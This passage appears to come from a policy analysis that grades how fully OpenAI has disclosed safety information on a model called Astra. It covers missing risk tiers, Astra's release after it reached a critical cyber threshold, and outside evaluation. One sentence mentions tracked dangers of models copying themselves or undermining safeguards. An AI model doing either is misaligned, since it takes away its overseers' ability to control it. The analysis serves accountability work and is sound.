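| 6. Changes, with reasons | Partly | Astra card's change log; GPT-5.3-Codex card | When OpenAI adopted its reading of the disputed rule |
| 7. Which models count, including internal ones | Partly | *Managing frontier AI risk*, on reviews before internal use | Which unreleased models OpenAI has |
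| 8. What it left out, and why | No | Astra card, which doesn't mention the missing tiers | Why they are missing |
| 9. Who has the fuller account | Partly | Congressional Research Service report on OpenAI's agreement with NIST | What OpenAI handed over |
| 10. How soon it publishes results | Answered | Astra card, dated the day of the launch | Whether later models will get the same treatment |
| 11. Whether an outsider has read the withheld part | Not yet | Transluce's announcement of its pilot | What Transluce will find, and how much of it OpenAI will let it publish |

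OpenAI has fully answered one of the first six questions, which cover what it promised at Seoul. Of the other five, which the commitments leave open, it has answered one, partly answered two and left two unanswered.

The missing tiers are the clearest failure. The exceptions in paragraph VII for risk and commercial sensitivity would hardly cover a number from one to three. OpenAI has a partial defence on the substance. Stelling and colleagues credit its Preparedness Framework with tracking several dangers closely related to loss of control, such as models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards, and the Astra card reports tests of whether the model behaves as intended. Some of the evidence may therefore be public under other headings, but a reader still has to assemble it and guess what OpenAI concluded from it.

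Question 3 matters more for safety. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reached a critical threshold until it had adequate controls. Astra reached that threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it. The company may have had adequate controls, or it may have changed the rule when it overhauled its safety controls in August. Either would be consistent with its promises if it explained which had happened. But only OpenAI, or an evaluator with deep access, could confirm whether the controls were adequate.

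Another grader might mark more harshly or more leniently. Question 5, for example, could count as a failure because OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators ten weeks after Astra's launch, or as nearly answered because the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in the week of its release. Publishing the marks alongside the documents lets readers settle such disagreements themselves.

OpenAI could improve several marks at almost no commercial cost by publishing the tiers, stating whether any outsider has reviewed its frameworks, and explaining how Astra's release fits its rule on critical models. It could do all of this without revealing how it built the model.
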